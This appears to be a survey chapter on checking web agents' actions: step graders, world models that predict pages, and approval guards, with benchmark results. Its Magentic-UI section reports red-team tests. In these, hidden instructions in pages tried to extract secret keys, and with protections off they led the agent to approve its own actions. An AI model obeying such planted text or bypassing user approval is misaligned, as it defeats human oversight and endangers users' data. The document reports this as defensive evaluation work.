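The idea of telling a web agent what changed on the page is older than both systems. Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-E*, called it "change observation". Their harness uses MutationObserver, a browser function that alerts a program whenever elements on the page change. The harness also watches attributes that show whether a menu is open. After a click, the model might receive a message that a pop-up has appeared, along with the elements in it.

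Abuelsaad and colleagues were mainly concerned with steps that look finished before they are. When an agent types a departure airport into a flight search, the site often opens a list of matching airports, and the field is not set until the agent picks one. Here the change on the page is a sign that more work remains, and if the harness counted every change as success, the agent might move on too soon.

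Agent-E completed 73% of the tasks on WebVoyager, but Abuelsaad and colleagues did not test it without change observation, so how much change observation contributed is unknown. They sorted the failures by whether the agent had detected them. In just under half, the agent gave a wrong answer or did the wrong thing without detecting the error. Booking.com was the worst, with undetected failures in 68.2% of tasks and reported ones in only 4.5%. Many undetected failures came from overlooking part of the request. In one other case, the agent entered a date in the wrong format and did not detect that Google Flights had reset it.

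WebFovea's fingerprint has the same weakness. Suppose the agent should pick 18 December but clicks on the 8th. The calendar closes, the text on the page changes and the focus moves. The fingerprint therefore changes, and the harness sends no note, just as it would send none after a click on the right day. Reading back the field's value is better, because the model can compare "08/12/2026" with the user's request. But this covers only the field the agent has just filled in, so it misses a date that the form resets later.

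A rule or a judge that compares screenshots must be given the step's goal to decide whether a change is the right one. Even then, it cannot detect a false success report from the page alone, because the fingerprint registers a large change and the page looks exactly as it should.

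## STEVE and Web-Shepherd: models that grade single steps

A check has to compare the step with the user's request to tell whether the 8th was the right day to click, and for most steps that takes a model. Researchers call a model that grades every step a process reward model. The word "reward" comes from training, where an agent that fails a 20-step task normally gets a single failing grade at the end. Grading each step shows which one to change.

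According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that grade single steps had already proved effective in mathematics. There, the model estimates the probability that one line of a solution is correct, given the problem and the lines before it. Steps on a web page are harder to grade because the effect of a click depends on the site as well as on the agent.

STEVE (2025) grades steps that the agent has already taken, so it can compare the screen before and after. Web-Shepherd (2025) grades actions that the agent has only proposed, so it can still prevent a mistake, but it has to predict what the action would do.

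### STEVE: grading after the action

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *STEVE*, trained an agent to operate Windows computers, including the web browser. They let the agent attempt thousands of tasks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each step:

*y*ₜ = *V*(*x*ₜ, {*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ}, *x*ₜ₊₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the screen before the step, *r*ₜ the agent's written reasoning, *a*ₜ its action and *x*ₜ₊₁ the screen afterwards. *V* is GPT-4o, and *y*ₜ is the label, good or bad. GPT-4o also receives the user's task, and a red box on the screenshot marks where the agent clicked.

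A step passes only if the agent's reasoning and action make sense for the task and the action had the expected result. In one example from the prompt, the agent means to open a text file but clicks on the Pictures folder, which opens. WebFovea's fingerprint would register a change here and send no note, whereas GPT-4o should label the step as harmful. In another example, the agent types "latest iPhone" into eBay's search bar when the results of that search are already on the screen. This step is also harmful because it is pointless, even if the typing works.

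The verifier needs the agent's reasoning to tell a bad plan from a misplaced click. But that reasoning can mislead the verifier, so Suh and colleagues hide the purpose of an action from the model that describes its effect. *OSReward* (2026) found the same problem in judges that grade whole tasks, which often accepted incomplete work because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen.

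To test the labels, Lu and colleagues graded a random sample of attempts by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them on 92.3% of the good actions among the first seven steps. A verifier that approved everything would score 100% on this measure, so the figure doesn't show how many bad actions GPT-4o approved. Agreement was lower after the seventh step, where the right action depends more on what came before. This is a problem for shopping tasks, where payment usually comes late.

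The labels helped in training. Lu and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, whereas ordinary imitation learns only from good actions. On a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, the agent trained on both good and bad actions completed 14.2%, compared with 7.1% for one trained by imitation. On the browser tasks, the rates were 36.8% and 21.0%. The overall difference was about 11 tasks. This suggests that bad steps are worth learning from, but it doesn't show how accurate the labels need to be, because Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o for all of them.

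### Web-Shepherd: a checklist before the action

A model can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and submit the best one. But as Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web-Shepherd*, an agent can't book eight nonrefundable plane tickets and keep the best, so it has to make a good choice before it books.

Web-Shepherd is a fairly small model that comes in two sizes, with three and eight billion parameters. It first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals. Then, for each action the agent proposes, it receives the checklist, the history, the page's accessibility tree and the agent's reason for the action. It writes a short comment and marks each subgoal "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

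Kim and colleagues keep the checklists coarse so that an agent can reach the goal by different routes. Setting several filters counts as one item, for example, and scrolling doesn't count at all. Suppose a user asks for a kettle in the shopping basket that costs less than £40 and has at least four stars. The checklist might be:

1. Search for kettles.
2. Filter the results by price and rating.
3. Open the page of a kettle that meets both conditions.
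4. Add one to the basket.

The agent has done the search. It could now set the price filter or open the first kettle on the list, which costs £65. For each item, Web-Shepherd adds the probability of "Yes" to half the probability of "In Progress", and the action's score is the average over all items. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Item | Set the price filter | Open the £65 kettle |
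|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Filter | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Open a suitable kettle | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Add to basket | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.37** | **0.32** |

The filter scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. If Web-Shepherd overlooked the price and gave the kettle 0.50 on the third item, opening the kettle would have the highest score, at 0.38.

The formula also has no term for harm. If one button adds the kettle alone and another adds it with a three-year warranty, both complete the last checklist item. The grader can reject the warranty only if it gives that item a lower score because of the warranty, or if the checklist mentions extras.

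### Choosing among five actions

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark for graders, WebRewardBench, from 776 steps in 220 tasks. Each step has one correct action, taken from a human demonstration, and four wrong ones. Models proposed the wrong actions, and the researchers removed any that would also have worked.

They report three measures. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct action's rank, so second place counts as one half. Step accuracy is the share of steps where the correct action comes first. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which it comes first at every step. A random order would give a mean reciprocal rank of about 46% and a step accuracy of 20%. The largest group of tasks, 121 from Mind2Web, gave these results:

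| Grader | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 59.8% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o, reference checklist | 70.2% | 51.3% | 11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B), its own checklist | 86.0% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B), reference checklist | 91.3% | 85.9% | 61.2% |

The checklist helps GPT-4o considerably, but training helps more. The reference checklists come with the benchmark and a new task wouldn't have one, so the third row is a better guide to Web-Shepherd's accuracy on new tasks. Kim and colleagues give more prominence to a trajectory accuracy of 85% on WebArena, but that figure comes from only 20 tasks.

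Accuracy also depends on using the model's probabilities to score actions. When Kim and colleagues used only the words "Yes", "In Progress" and "No" from a single reply, the larger model's average trajectory accuracy was 14.8%. Using the probabilities from that reply raised it to 48.2%, and averaging them over five replies raised it to 63.7%. The words allow only a few different scores, so many candidates probably tied when scored that way.

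The next test was whether better grades lead to more completed tasks. On WebArena-lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected scoring programs, the harness collected five candidate actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest grade. The success rates were:

| Grader | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% | not tested |
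| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 34.55% | 39.39% |

In the paper's detailed results, Web-Shepherd's advantage over GPT-4o-mini as the grader is 10.3 points with a checklist and 18.8 without one. The abstract gives this advantage as 10.9 points, but in the detailed results that is the advantage over using no grader.

A poor grader can be worse than none. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini ranked actions little better than chance on WebRewardBench, and the agent completed 13 fewer tasks with its grades than without them. Even when GPT-4o-mini had a checklist, the stronger agent completed eight fewer. Pacaud and colleagues saw the same pattern in their robot.

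Web-Shepherd's written comments helped less than its choices. The agent completed 27.88% of the tasks when it received the comments and could revise its action. As with the warnings that Han, Lee and Choi tested, the harness can be more effective when it controls the action than when it sends the agent a message.

Kim and colleagues describe three common errors that Web-Shepherd made. It sometimes misjudged what an action would do, for example by giving a low grade to a scroll that would have revealed the Save button. It also misread the current page or ignored earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat itself. Some checklists included things that didn't exist, such as a filter on a site that has none. A grader like STEVE's would avoid many errors of the first kind because it can see the result of the action.

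### GUI-Shepherd: how good the labels need to be

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used one grader both to choose actions and to train an agent. The agent operates Android phones, but the method would work for websites too. The grader receives the instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, and answers yes or no. It learned from 52,000 human-labelled steps, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

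On 116 phone tasks, the agent alone succeeded on 32.8%. Letting the grader pick from three candidate actions raised this to 37.9%, and training the agent with its grades raised it to 40.5%. Training with only a grade for the whole task gave 37.0%. Grading every step therefore gained about four tasks over grading only the whole task, a difference that could easily be chance.

Chen and colleagues also varied the source of the labels and used each resulting grader to choose actions:

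| Source of labels | Correct labels | Grader's accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Better labels clearly made the grader more accurate. Agents also completed more tasks when the grader had better labels, but the best and worst graders differed by only three tasks.

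Another of their tests suggests that a separate grader may add little. On recorded phone tasks, the agent chose the right type of action 77.4% of the time. This rose to 80.8% when it generated three candidates and ranked them by its own probabilities, and to 81.1% when GUI-Shepherd ranked three candidates instead. Most of the improvement came from considering several actions. Going from eight candidates to 16 brought no further benefit.

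### Step graders in 2026

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebArbiter* that a checklist can fail when a page's layout changes, and that a grader using one may approve an action that looks right but isn't. WebArbiter instead derives criteria from the task and the current page, uses them to compare two proposed actions, and picks one.

Their benchmark has 1,150 steps from four collections of web tasks, each again with one correct action and four wrong ones. WebArbiter ranked the correct action first in 74.6% of steps, 9.1 percentage points more than GPT-5. A version built on a newer base model reaches 76.66%, according to the model page for *WebArbiter* (2026). Ranking the correct action above one alternative is much easier than ranking it above all four. GPT-5 preferred the correct action in 82.1% of paired comparisons, but ranked it first in only 65.5% of steps.

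When Zhang and colleagues used WebArbiter to choose actions on WebArena-lite, it beat Web-Shepherd by up to 6.4 points. That is a moderate improvement in about a year, and agents have improved much more. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 71.6% on the full WebArena benchmark with a system that divides planning, clicking and reviewing among several modules. The tasks differ from those in WebArena-lite, but the gap is large enough to make the early search results look dated. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for a grader to catch, and it loses more when the grader overrules a correct action.

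Other researchers have changed what the grader assesses. Opening a menu, for example, is useful only if the next click picks the right option, so *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) grades groups of related actions as well as single ones. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge decides which subgoal each step aims at, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. The feasibility check could catch a checklist item that asks for a filter the site doesn't have.

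### What a wrong grade does

When a grader chooses actions, a single wrong score can make the agent take the wrong one. If the £65 kettle gets the highest score, the agent opens its page. The agent can go back from that page, but it can't undo a payment. Errors also add up over a task. If a grader picks the right action 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes in ten steps.

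In training, one wrong grade usually matters less. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent propose several actions for the same page without carrying them out, and a model grades each one 1 or 0. The training method then subtracts the group's average from each grade, so grades of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for four actions become +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The agent becomes more likely to take the first two actions and less likely to take the others. If the second action was a mistake, this update reinforces it, but correct grades on similar pages can reverse the effect.

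Subtracting the average grade also means that a lenient grader does less harm. He and colleagues compared a strict grader, which approved about half of all actions, with a lenient one that approved more than 70%. The agent trained with the strict grader completed 36.8% of WebVoyager tasks, and the one trained with the lenient grader completed 36.6%, up from 27.5% before training. But if a grader approves every action in a group, the adjusted grades are all zero and the agent learns nothing from that page.

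This protection fails when the errors are consistent. If the grader always approves an order with a preselected warranty and rejects attempts to remove it, each update makes the agent more likely to leave the warranty in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A verifier that looks at the screen after the action has a similar weakness. STEVE's verifier would probably approve a step if the page falsely reported success, and training would then teach the agent to trust that page.

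One way to limit the damage is never to reward single steps. Guo and colleagues use rules that only subtract points:

- An action that fails to execute costs points.
- A step that leads to a new address costs nothing, and neither does a click on an element that responds to clicks.
- Any other step costs points if the screen stays exactly the same.
- If the screen did change, a model decides whether the step made progress, and the step costs points if it didn't.

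The agent can earn points for its actions only from a separate judge's assessment of the whole attempt, so a bad step that passes the rules avoids a penalty but earns no reward from the rules. The rules are also easy to satisfy. For example, a click on the wrong day in a calendar passes the second rule, so no model compares the click with the task.

### Comparing grades with the true state

Measuring a grader's errors requires correct grades, which people usually have to supply. For *SeekJudge* (2026), people labelled about 5,000 steps, of which about 500 were errors. A grader that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time without finding any errors. *SeekJudge* therefore reports how many of the errors a grader finds, how many of the steps it flags are really errors, and a score that combines the two.

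Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, recorded the facts automatically. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten websites they built. Each site has a model of its high-level state, including the open page, the filters in use and the details the agent has seen so far. Every relevant click first updates this model, and the site then draws the page from it. The harness can therefore log "searched", "opened this item" or "added it to the cart" without interpreting a screenshot.

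Chung and colleagues used the log to study agents rather than graders. Three small agents had similar success rates, between 34% and 37%, but failed in different ways. UI-TARS found the right item in 49.2% of tasks and completed 73.9% of those. GUI-Owl found the right item in only 43.3% of tasks but completed 78.6% of those. They also used the log to line up a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and find the last state the two shared. For most agents, the most common first wrong step was opening the wrong item's page.

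A grader's scores could be checked against the same log. If Web-Shepherd marked "Open a suitable kettle" as complete, the log would show whether the agent had opened the right one. This would test only some of the errors that matter, because WebStep draws every page from the true state, so its pages never show a success that didn't happen. WebStep also leaves out delays and other irregularities of live sites.

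Even with a perfect log, it can be unclear whether a step was good. Many WebStep tasks include decoys that match the target in everything the results page shows, such as title and price, and differ only in a detail on their own page, such as the seller. The log shows that an agent that opens a decoy first picked the wrong item, but the choice was reasonable given what the agent could see. A grader that looks only at the results page can't tell the decoy from the target either, unless it can predict what the next page will show.

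## WebDreamer: predicting the next page before acting

A world model predicts what the environment will show after a proposed action. In November 2024, Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a world model. At each step, a language model describes what each candidate action would do to the page, a judge scores the descriptions, and the harness carries out the action with the best score. WebDreamer writes out its assumptions about the next page before the judge scores them, whereas Web-Shepherd scores proposed actions directly and can leave such assumptions unstated.

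### Why the agent can't just try the action

Agents that use tree search find out what an action does by taking it. They look at the result, go back, try another action, and continue from the most promising page. Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with such an agent on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted sites with tasks that involve images. To go back, the tree-search agent resets the site and repeats its earlier actions up to the point where it will try a different one.

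An agent can't reset a live shop after trying an action. If it presses Pay to see what happens, it buys the ticket, and if it sends a message to a seller, it can't take the message back. Trying every action is also slow, because the agent has to wait for the site to respond each time.

A simulated click has no effect on the site, so the agent can simulate clicking the Pay button repeatedly without making a payment. However, the resulting page is only a prediction and may be wrong.

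### One step of WebDreamer

Let *o* be the current observation and *a* a proposed action. The function sim(*o*, *a*) returns a predicted outcome, and score rates that outcome against the user's task. From the set *A*ₜ of candidates at step *t*, the agent chooses

*a*ₜ = arg max score(sim(*o*ₜ, *a*)), over all *a* in *A*ₜ

The horizon *H* is the number of steps that sim looks ahead. A full step goes like this:

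1. A language model proposes several actions, and a second prompt removes those that clearly don't serve the task.
2. For each remaining action, the world model writes a short description of what would change on the page. If *H* is greater than 1, a language model picks a plausible next action from that description, and the world model predicts its effect too.
3. GPT-4o judges whether the predicted outcome completes the task (1), is on track (0.5) or is wrong (0). The harness averages these marks over several simulations and judgements.
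4. The harness carries out the best action and observes the real page.
5. The loop starts again, until the agent stops, reaches the step limit or repeats an action more than three times.

In the paper's example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. WebDreamer simulates two steps for each option. For "Electronics", it might predict a page of subcategories and then, after a simulated click on one of them, a list of disks. "Office Products" might lead to paper and pens. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, which could be the average of three scores of 1 and two of 0.5. The harness clicks "Electronics", discards the rest of the simulation and plans again from the real page. If the prediction was wrong, the agent has opened one useless page.

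### Results against plain and tree-search agents

All three agents in this comparison used GPT-4o. The plain agent chooses each action from the current page without looking ahead, while WebDreamer looks one step ahead.

| Measure | Plain agent | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on live sites | 26.0% | not possible | 37.0% |
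| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on live sites | 20.2% | not possible | 25.0% |
| Actions per task, shopping site | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Seconds per task, shopping site | 88 | 786 | 179 |

The paper's breakdown by site lists WebDreamer at 23.2% on VisualWebArena, which differs from the overall result by one task. WebDreamer completed about 14, 11 and 5 more tasks than the plain agent on the three benchmarks. A gain of five tasks could be chance, but WebDreamer did better on all three. It also took about a quarter as long as tree search.

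To test whether the gain came from simulation, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation step and had the judge score the actions directly. On the shopping tasks, only a small part of the gain remained.

Looking two or three steps ahead made WebDreamer worse, though it still beat the plain agent. The model tended to propose next actions that suited the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. Every branch then seemed to lead towards the goal, and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

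One of the paper's accuracy tests would not detect this problem. When GPT-4o made the predictions, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong one 81% of the time on 141 recorded pages. Ties count as correct, so a world model that made all actions look equally good would score 100%.

Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B. A program clicked around live websites, and another model described the difference between the screenshots before and after each action, which produced 3.1 million training examples. With Dreamer-7B, the agent completed 21.9%, 35.0% and 24.0% of the tasks on the three benchmarks, close to the results with GPT-4o. When the agent used the same model before this training, it did no better than the plain agent on two of the three.

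### Rejecting every candidate

WebDreamer always carries out its best candidate, even if all of them are bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge reject the whole set. The judge scores each simulated outcome 0, 0.5 or 1 and writes a reason. If no action's score reaches a threshold, the harness sends the rejected actions and the reasons back to the agent's model, which proposes new ones. The harness then simulates and judges those too.

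The number of rounds is limited. If no action has reached the threshold by the last round, the harness carries out the highest-scoring one anyway. That is reasonable for choosing a menu, since the agent has to do something, but before a payment it would be safer to stop.

With Qwen3-VL-Plus as its model, this agent completed 24.5% of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks. WebDreamer and a plain *ReAct* agent each completed 22.7%, about four tasks fewer. On Online-Mind2Web, the new agent completed 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and *ReAct* 12.7%. Shen and colleagues also added the components one at a time on 56 tasks from a classified-ads site. *ReAct* completed 17 tasks, WebDreamer 18, WebDreamer with regeneration 19, and the version in which the world model also advised the agent on what to propose 20. Differences of one task are weak evidence that a component helps.

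In this study, WebDreamer's simulation gave no improvement over the plain agent on VisualWebArena as a whole. With another model, GLM-4.5V, it raised the number of completed classified-ads tasks from 12 to 19. The benefit Gu and colleagues measured with GPT-4o may therefore not carry over to other models.

### Predictions that draw on tutorials

A language model may know roughly how online shops work but not where to find the refund form on a particular site. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in three models. Given a page and an action, the models picked the real next page over a similarly worded one 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they had to plan a whole task, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the real procedure. With a relevant tutorial in the prompt, that rose to between 85% and 95%.

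R-WoM therefore retrieves tutorials for the task and gives them to the world model. It also ranks the simulated outcomes, because several plausible ones can tie on a three-point scale. On 113 WebArena tasks for which tutorials existed, R-WoM beat the best alternative by about two to four percentage points, depending on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed 34.6% of tasks, compared with 32.8% for an agent that read the tutorials without simulating outcomes and 31.9% for WebDreamer. R-WoM's predictions stayed useful up to about three steps ahead, whereas WebDreamer's success declined beyond two.

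This comparison left out an agent whose judge reads the tutorials but sees no predictions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, added one and tested it on 360 desktop tasks. They also replaced the world model with the real future. The harness saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out a candidate action, took a screenshot and restored the machine. In the following results, the agent and the judge both had tutorials, and each task had a limit of 50 steps:

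| What the judge saw of the future | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Text prediction, one step | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| Real screenshot, one step | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| Real screenshots, three steps | 58.0% | 72.3% |

Even perfect predictions of the next page added almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the judge, which failed to recognize progress or completion in real screenshots, a problem better predictions can't fix. Simulation did help when there was no tutorial, so tutorials and predictions probably supply some of the same information.

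The study doesn't settle whether simulation is worthwhile at a checkout. Its tasks ran on virtual machines, where a wrong click wastes a few steps, and the score counts only completed tasks. Gu and colleagues proposed simulation largely because some wrong clicks on live sites can't be undone, and neither study measures how many of those clicks simulation prevents.

### A world model as an optional tool

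WebDreamer's harness runs the simulation at every step. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to run a simulation. They tested nine models on two grid games, indoor navigation, and handling objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

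On average, six of the nine models did worse with the simulator than without it, two did slightly better and one did the same. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Agents often replanned repeatedly without making progress. Agents that made more calls to the simulator succeeded less often, although hard tasks may have caused both. Requiring a simulation before each action lowered success further.

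Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images, with a video generator as the world model. In these tests, the models tended to use a simulation to confirm a guess they had already made, and the generator could produce a plausible picture to fit even a wrong guess. They recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, as WebDreamer does.

Comparing candidate actions helps only if they differ. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that phone agents are often so confident that their candidate actions vary little, so a judge has little to choose between. They conclude that predictions are more useful when the agent sees them before proposing an action than when a judge uses them to check the proposals.

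### WebOperator: loading the real page in a second tab

An agent can get real evidence about some actions before committing to them. In *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), when the agent proposes opening an address and the harness can't determine whether it is valid, the harness first loads it in a second browser tab, inspects the page and closes the tab. Both tabs share the same login, so the second shows what the agent would see in the first. If the address is invalid, the harness rejects the action and gives the agent the reason.

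WebOperator, a tree-search agent, also uses a second tab when it sometimes needs to return to an earlier page. The harness opens the nearest address that reliably reproduces that part of the site, then repeats later actions such as scrolling or filling in a box. Before each action, it compares the element it is about to use and the surrounding elements with a stored copy of the accessibility tree. If they don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

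The second tab gives real evidence because its page comes from the site's server. Suppose engineering work has closed the line to York on 18 December. A world model might still predict a list of morning trains, because search pages usually show one. The second tab would show that there are no morning trains.

But this is safe only if loading the page doesn't change anything. By convention, browsers fetch pages with GET requests and submit changes with other types, such as POST. WebOperator relies on this convention, so after an action it treats GET requests as harmless and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests as a sign that something changed. Before an action, it flags pressing Enter and clicking most buttons as risky, but not clicking links.

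Sites don't have to follow the convention, so a link that logs the user out or adds an item to the basket may use an ordinary GET request. Opening it in a second tab has the same effect as opening it in the first, because the tabs share one login and usually one basket. Dihan and colleagues list logging out as a destructive action, but a log-out link that uses GET would pass both of their checks.

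The check before the action also raises many false alarms. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged changed anything, according to the later test. A false alarm does little harm, because WebOperator only postpones the action and tries safer ones first. When an action changes something on the server, WebOperator stops trying to return to any earlier page, because the stored copies may no longer be valid.

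WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. In a smaller test of 155 tasks, rebuilding pages in a second tab raised the number completed from 91 to 93, which could be chance. The rules for choosing which action to try next, including when to put off a risky one, had already added 11 completed tasks.

### Simulated false success

An agent can't test a payment in a second tab, because sending the request there would make the payment. A world model can predict the result without sending anything, but it may predict a confirmation page that the real site would never show. If the judge approves the action because of that page, the result is a simulated false success. This differs from a false success report because the site hasn't reported anything yet, and the agent's own system has produced both the evidence and the approval.

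Suppose the agent has reached the payment page, but the user's card has expired. It could press Pay, open the order summary or edit the card details. For Pay, the world model predicts a page with a booking reference. The judge compares that page with the request for a ticket and gives Pay a score of 1. The other two actions are at best on track, so they get 0.5. With a horizon of one step, only an action that seems to finish the task can score 1, so the scoring favours the most consequential button on the page.

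Here the site would reject the card, and the agent would lose one step. The mistake is more serious if the payment goes through for the wrong order, for example because the date has reset to today. WebDreamer is partly protected against this because its world model receives the screenshot, the earlier predicted changes and the action, but not the user's request. In Mei and colleagues' formulation, the world model also receives the goal and the agent's reasoning, so it could predict a confirmation page showing "18 December" because the user asked for that date, even though the form holds another.

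In their scoring prompt, Gu and colleagues warn the judge that predicted changes "may not actually be faithful to the real website interactions", and that an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. This helps when the model predicts a booking reference after a click on Search, but not when it predicts a confirmation page after a click on Pay, because that prediction is reasonable. The judge also gets the current screenshot, so it may catch a wrong date, but the screenshot doesn't show whether the bank will accept the card or whether the last seat has gone.

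Predictions may err towards success. Gu and colleagues removed failed interactions from Dreamer-7B's training data, so the model had few failures to learn from. A program that clicks at random probably also completes few purchases. In a similar case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of video models for robots, the instruction stated that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed it lifting the carton cleanly. The paper attributes this to training data made up mostly of successes. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports the same tendency in the board game Diplomacy, where plans made inside a language model succeeded far less often when the researchers replayed them in the real game engine. Diplomacy is harder to predict than most websites, however, because it depends on what opponents do.

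None of these results shows how often a web agent's world model predicts a confirmation page that doesn't appear, and measuring general similarity to the real page wouldn't show it either. A prediction can closely resemble the real page and still lack the one detail that decides the next action, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based world models. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a judge must pick out the real next page from several alternatives using only the prediction. For payments, the alternatives would need to include pages reporting a declined card and a sold-out train.

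Until someone measures this, a prediction is better used to stop a payment than to approve one. If the world model predicts that clicking Pay will also buy insurance, the agent can recheck the order, and a false alarm delays the payment by a few seconds. If the model predicts a confirmation page, the harness still has to check the order against the request or ask the user to approve it, because the prediction is not evidence that the order is right or that the payment will succeed.

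## Magentic-UI: checks before actions that cannot be undone

An agent that asked for approval before every click would save its user little work, so the harness needs a way to decide which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built at Microsoft that has such a method. One model plans the task and hands the steps to other models that browse the web, write code or open files. The user approves the plan before it starts and can take over the browser at any point.

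### The action guard

Before Magentic-UI carries out an action, a filter called the action guard decides whether the user has to approve it. The developers gave each type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the harness asks the user to approve or reject it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a judge decides whether to ask the user.

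The judge is necessary because it is often hard to tell an action's effect from its type. On a ticket site, for example, the agent clicks both to open the calendar and to pay. The judge receives a description of the proposed action and the history of the task. Its prompt lists reasons to ask the user for approval, such as effects that are hard to undo, involve private data or reach other people. The prompt's examples include submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase. An ordinary search query needs no approval, but the judge should ask when the case is unclear.

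With fixed labels, a file upload always waits for the user's approval, regardless of a model's judgment. But an action labelled "never" doesn't reach the judge, so nothing corrects a wrong label. For example, if a developer gave that label to the action of opening a web address, the agent could, without asking, open a link that logs the user out or adds items to a basket.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to put something in the basket. Four wanted approval specifically for risky actions such as payments, and two preferred more approval requests than were strictly necessary. Four also wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting, which would help when, for example, a user buying a train ticket wants the train shown but not the insurance.

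Asking the user doesn't guarantee a careful check. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust the answer anyway. The search was harmless, and people may check a payment more carefully, but the study didn't measure how often they approve a wrong payment.

Mozannar and colleagues also did not measure how often the guard is wrong. The benchmark runs approved every action automatically. In a separate test, they tested the system against 24 attacks, most of which tried to make it reveal secret keys or follow instructions hidden in a page or file. None succeeded, but the guard was only one of several protections. Magentic-UI also asks the user to approve new plans, uses a browser without the user's logins, and runs in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. In one of the 24 cases, the agent printed the machine's settings,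 which can include secret keys, and nothing leaked only because the sandbox held no keys.

When the researchers switched off the protections, hidden instructions led the agent to log into Magentic-UI's interface and approve its own actions. Approval is therefore useful only if the agent can't reach the Approve button. The normal version blocks the agent from opening the interface's address.

### WebGuard: predicting how serious an action is

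Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, measured how well models predict the consequences of an action before it happens. They use three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that the user can undo at once | Following a link, using a search box, typing a review without posting it |
| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, changing the language, adding an item to the basket |
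| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects, or effects on others, including legal and financial ones | Posting a review, booking a test drive, sending an email |

The dataset has 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators had up to an hour on each site to find the actions that change something. They carried out an action only if they couldn't tell its effect otherwise, and could correct the label after seeing the result. About 22% of the actions are labeled HIGH, 46% LOW and 32% SAFE.

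A predictor receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the levels, and outputs one level. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 1,982 of the actions and tested it on the rest. The table compares it with the same model before training, using screenshots as input:

| Test actions | Correct level, before | Correct level, after | HIGH actions found, before | HIGH actions found, after |
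|---|---|---|---|---|
| From sites used in training | 39.0% | 86.7% | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| From new sites of a familiar kind | 42.8% | 87.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| From little-visited sites | 26.6% | 84.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
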